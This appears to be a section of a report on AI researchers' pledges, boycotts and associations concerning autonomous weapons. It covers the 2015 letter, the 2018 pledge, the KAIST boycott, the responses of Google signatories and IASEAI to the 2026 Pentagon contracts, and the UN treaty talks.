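The Star Wars boycott gives him some support, since a few refusals can leave a programme short of staff when it depends on rare skills. But Google could still deliver Gemini to the Pentagon if everyone who had trained it quit, though its later models would suffer. A threat to quit could therefore stop the contract only if Google's leaders believed it beforehand and feared losing the staff more than they wanted the deal.

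Some invented figures illustrate when that might happen. Suppose that losing an ordinary engineer costs Google $1 million and losing a star costs $50 million. Losing a hundred engineers would then cost $100 million and losing ten stars $500 million, so Turner would be right about which group matters more. The dozen resignations over Maven would have cost $12 million, more than the $9 million contract. Google's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which is more than the cost of losing the hundred engineers but less than the cost of losing the ten stars.

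The stars' advantage depends on Google believing they would leave. If its leaders think each star has only a one in five chance of leaving, the expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the contract is worth. Google might also offer some of them large bonuses to stay. After February 2026, it also had to consider the punishment for refusing the contract. Anthropic estimated its own losses in the billions, more than Google would lose at these prices if ten stars left.

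The Maven protest counts against Turner's theory, because thousands of mostly obscure employees won without any known threat from a star. The failure of the 600 signatures in April 2026 fits his theory, but it fits two other explanations equally well. By then the government was punishing a company that had refused, and Google had dismissed dozens of workers in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

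Nobody has tested the theory's claim that ten stars would have succeeded. There is no public evidence that any of them threatened to leave before Google signed. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat, but this assumes that a threat would have worked. Dean left Google in August, more than three months after it signed, and did not publicly connect his departure with the contract.

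Anthropic's refusal comes closest to testing whether people with scarce skills can influence the Pentagon itself, since a whole company of them held out. The Pentagon did find Anthropic hard to replace. It allowed six months for the changeover and kept negotiating after declaring the company a risk. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. But the Pentagon did not accept the two limits, and within nine weeks of the deadline it had agreements covering eight other companies.

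## AI researchers' pledges and associations

In 2018 Google DeepMind promised never to support autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, made the same promise. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon contained no binding limit on such weapons, so everyone at the company who had made the promise had to decide what keeping it required.

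### The 2015 letter

The campaign behind the promise began in July 2015, when Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the first signers. Fourteen were current or former presidents of the field's organisations, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

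The signers wanted governments to agree on "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The wording did not cover defensive systems or weapons that a person supervises closely enough. Eventually 20,171 people signed, according to a copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. Of these, 2,981, or about 15 per cent, were AI or robotics researchers.

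In the letter, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, the signers appealed to precedent, writing that chemists and biologists had "broadly supported" the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. This overstates the American chemists' support, since their society campaigned against the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and did not reverse its position for 45 years. The signers also feared that anyone who built AI weapons would "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. The anthropologists who wrote the 1967 statement on secret research had similar worries about their discipline's reputation.

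### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had helped organise the letter, announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The institute reported that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The individuals included Elon Musk, Russell, Walsh and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Two professional societies, the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society, signed as organisations.

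The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which now has 5,218 signatures, commits signatories to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. It also calls on governments to pass laws against them, and presents the signatories' promise as something to rely on while there are none.

Unlike the 2015 letter, which called on governments to act, the pledge committed the people who signed it. An engineer at a missile company who thinks her country should build autonomous weapons until its enemies give them up could sign the letter in good conscience and keep her job. To sign the pledge, she would have to change jobs, because it applied immediately, regardless of what anyone else did.

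The signatories argued on moral grounds that machines should not make decisions to kill for which nobody would be culpable. They also made the practical argument that autonomous weapons would be destabilising, because they make it easier to kill people and harder to trace the killings. The moral argument, unlike Dario Amodei's objection in 2026, does not depend on the technology's limitations.

The word "support" makes the 2018 pledge hard to apply. A researcher who designs an autonomous drone has plainly broken it, but it is much less clear whether she breaks it by improving a general-purpose model that her employer also sells to an army. The pledge has no procedure for settling such questions, and no penalty. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars could each tell whether they had kept their word, because they had promised not to seek or accept money from one named programme.

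### The boycott of KAIST

A few months before the pledge, some of the same researchers threatened to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities. In February 2018 KAIST had opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean newspapers reported that the centre was joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Other reports mentioned armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. Hanwha also made cluster munitions and a sentry robot, and Norway had excluded it from a national investment fund on ethical grounds.

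On 4 April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST that Walsh had organised. They said they would not visit the institute, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signers included Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but nobody from a South Korean institution. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) includes the letter and the signers' names.

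KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said he was "saddened" and that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. He told Times Higher Education that the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*). Crowder (2018) reported that Walsh at first thought this left "some questions unanswered". But on 9 April, five days after the announcement, the researchers called off the boycott. Walsh told New Atlas (2018) that he applauded KAIST "for doing the right thing".

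The boycott probably worked because it threatened KAIST with a large loss and asked for little. It covered the whole university, so KAIST's other AI researchers could have lost their foreign collaborators over a single defence project. A university needs those collaborators far more than a weapons laboratory does, and it can't easily replace researchers like Bengio or Hinton. To end the boycott, Shin only had to repeat in public what he said was already true. The boycotters didn't ask him to close the centre or drop Hanwha.

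If Shin was telling the truth, the boycott may have changed very little. The researchers had asked for his assurance and accepted it. Neither their letter nor their 9 April announcement provided for anyone to inspect the centre or read its contracts, so KAIST could have broken the promise without the researchers finding out.

An inspection might have revealed little anyway, because software that steers an unmanned cargo aircraft can also steer an armed one, and an army can decide years later how much control a person will have over the weapon. Hanwha could also have done the forbidden work itself or taken it to a company that had no interest in academic visitors. The boycott is good evidence that eminent researchers can quickly get a public commitment from a university, but not that they can stop a weapon from being built.

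### What the signatories did in 2026

Eight years later, the promise became much harder for the signatories at Google to keep, because doing so might have meant giving up their jobs. Besides Hassabis and Dean, these signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and at least two vice-presidents.

Alex Turner, who resigned over the contract, thinks the signatories who stayed broke the pledge. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that Google gave up its ability to restrict how the military used Gemini, and that the Pentagon plainly wants autonomous weapons, having requested more money for them that year than for the Marine Corps. He concludes that anyone who keeps improving Gemini is supporting the development of such weapons. He sees three honest options for a signatory: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that she no longer holds to it, or quit.

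A signatory could reply that failing to prohibit a use in a contract is different from helping with that use. The Pentagon also buys email and spreadsheet software, and few people would say that the programmers who write it support every weapon the Pentagon builds. But unlike a spreadsheet, a general AI model might be able to pick a target. I expect reasonable signatories to disagree about this, which is why Turner's first option matters most. A signatory who thinks the contract is compatible with her pledge can explain why in a paragraph.

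Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. The decision may have kept some signatories from doing work that would clearly have broken their pledge, but it is not known whether the pledge influenced it.

Dean did more in public than the others. He repeated his opposition to autonomous weapons on social media and signed the court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner approached him about it. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead a body to review Google's military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. The pledge allowed Turner to ask Dean to keep a promise he had already made, rather than persuade him from scratch, but it gave Turner no way to insist.

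In August Dean left to found a company with three colleagues. He said they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and that Google's chief executive had tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, whatever his reasons. Dean did stop working for a company that supplies the Pentagon, but his departure can't be attributed to the pledge, because he gave other reasons for it. There were other reasons to leave at the time. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes a laboratory whose main new model had missed three release dates, as well as the dispute over defence contracts.

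### The association that didn't hold its poll

Researchers outside the companies risked less by speaking up. On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was finishing its annual conference in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Russell chairs the association's steering committee, and one of its working groups dealt with autonomous weapons.

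Turner asked Russell at lunch for a statement. By Turner's account, Russell agreed and offered to arrange a vote. At the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. Nitzberg told the audience that the association would ask its members' opinions and that non-members could join at the desk, which Turner did for $75.

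Nitzberg had also sent Turner the terms by text message. The poll would close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of the voters agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association. Otherwise he would sign one personally and invite others to add their names. On Thursday morning Turner could not find a poll. He writes that neither the poll nor any statement ever appeared, and that Nitzberg later refunded his fee.

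The association's reasons are known through Turner's summary of what Nitzberg told him, which may be incomplete or inexact. Nitzberg said the association needed more time to draft a statement and didn't know which principle to cite. He saw advantages and drawbacks in joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon, and he wanted to improve the association's procedures for such situations first. He later said Anthropic's statement had made one from the association unnecessary.

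Several of these are good reasons. The American Mathematical Society took a year to get from a motion on Star Wars to a ballot, and the American Psychological Association's experience in 2005, when its board adopted a policy by email in five days, shows the risk of acting quickly. On stage, Russell said only that the association was "likely" to poll its members and would try to do so if there was time. That is weaker than the promise Turner remembers, though Nitzberg's announcement had no such condition.

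An association for ethical AI could also reasonably have doubted, on principle, whether the proposed statement defended the right thing. The statement concerned a company's freedom to refuse a customer without being ruined for it. It didn't condemn autonomous weapons, and when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell answered that it seemed to be "up to them".

But lack of time explains only the first few days. Google didn't sign for another two months, and the lawsuits lasted even longer. Support also became more useful to Anthropic after it refused, because the punishment came afterwards. The association had taken positions before. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that it ended its first conference, in February 2025, with a ten-point call to action. Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, didn't have to consult any members, and he issued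 a statement on the day of the deadline asking lawmakers to turn Anthropic's limits into law.

Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the explanation. That is a guess, and he was disappointed with people he had admired, but they evidently found it easier to endorse a limit in general than to defend it against a particular government. Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Nitzberg had all signed a call in September 2025 for international limits on AI, which named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of what to prohibit. Bengio's office told Turner in Paris that he would not make a statement about Anthropic, and gave no reason.

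### Conference rules and researchers' opinions

The field's larger bodies have mostly let their members decide for themselves whether to do military work. AAAI adapted its code of ethics from the ACM's, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM code outright. Both therefore share its permissive approach to weapons.

NeurIPS and ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences, have no members to discipline, but researchers badly want to publish there. The NeurIPS code of ethics prohibits papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. ICML asks authors for a statement on the wider impact of their work, and has let them use a standard sentence if they see nothing worth discussing. Neither conference rejects papers just because the military funded the research.

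The NeurIPS rule is the strictest of these. It bars papers whose primary goal is killing people, but it would allow a paper on a better general-purpose model.

Surveys suggest that researchers distinguish between kinds of military work more sharply than these rules do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI professionals in American industry for Georgetown University and found that most were neutral or positive about working with the Pentagon.

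These results are compatible and resemble the poll in which physicists opposed deploying Star Wars but favoured research on it. They also suggest why it is hard to organise against an "all lawful use" contract. Such a contract covers both logistics, which most researchers accept, and the weapons they reject, and staff can't tell which their model is being used for. Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and the current generation of AI models, so opinion may have changed since.

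### The talks at the United Nations

The signers of the 2015 letter wanted a treaty, and governments took a small step towards one in November 2026. Countries were already discussing autonomous weapons at the UN before the letter, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most of the others want.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the draft mandate proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference in Geneva, 98 countries backed a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous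 weapons*.

The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to accept binding limits. Early on 21 November, the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding. The conference's president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

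The president expected the talks to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that countries may keep under regulation. Even a binding agreement might therefore permit some weapons that the 2018 signatories have promised not to support. The signatories meant their pledge to substitute for missing laws, which will not exist until at least 2028.
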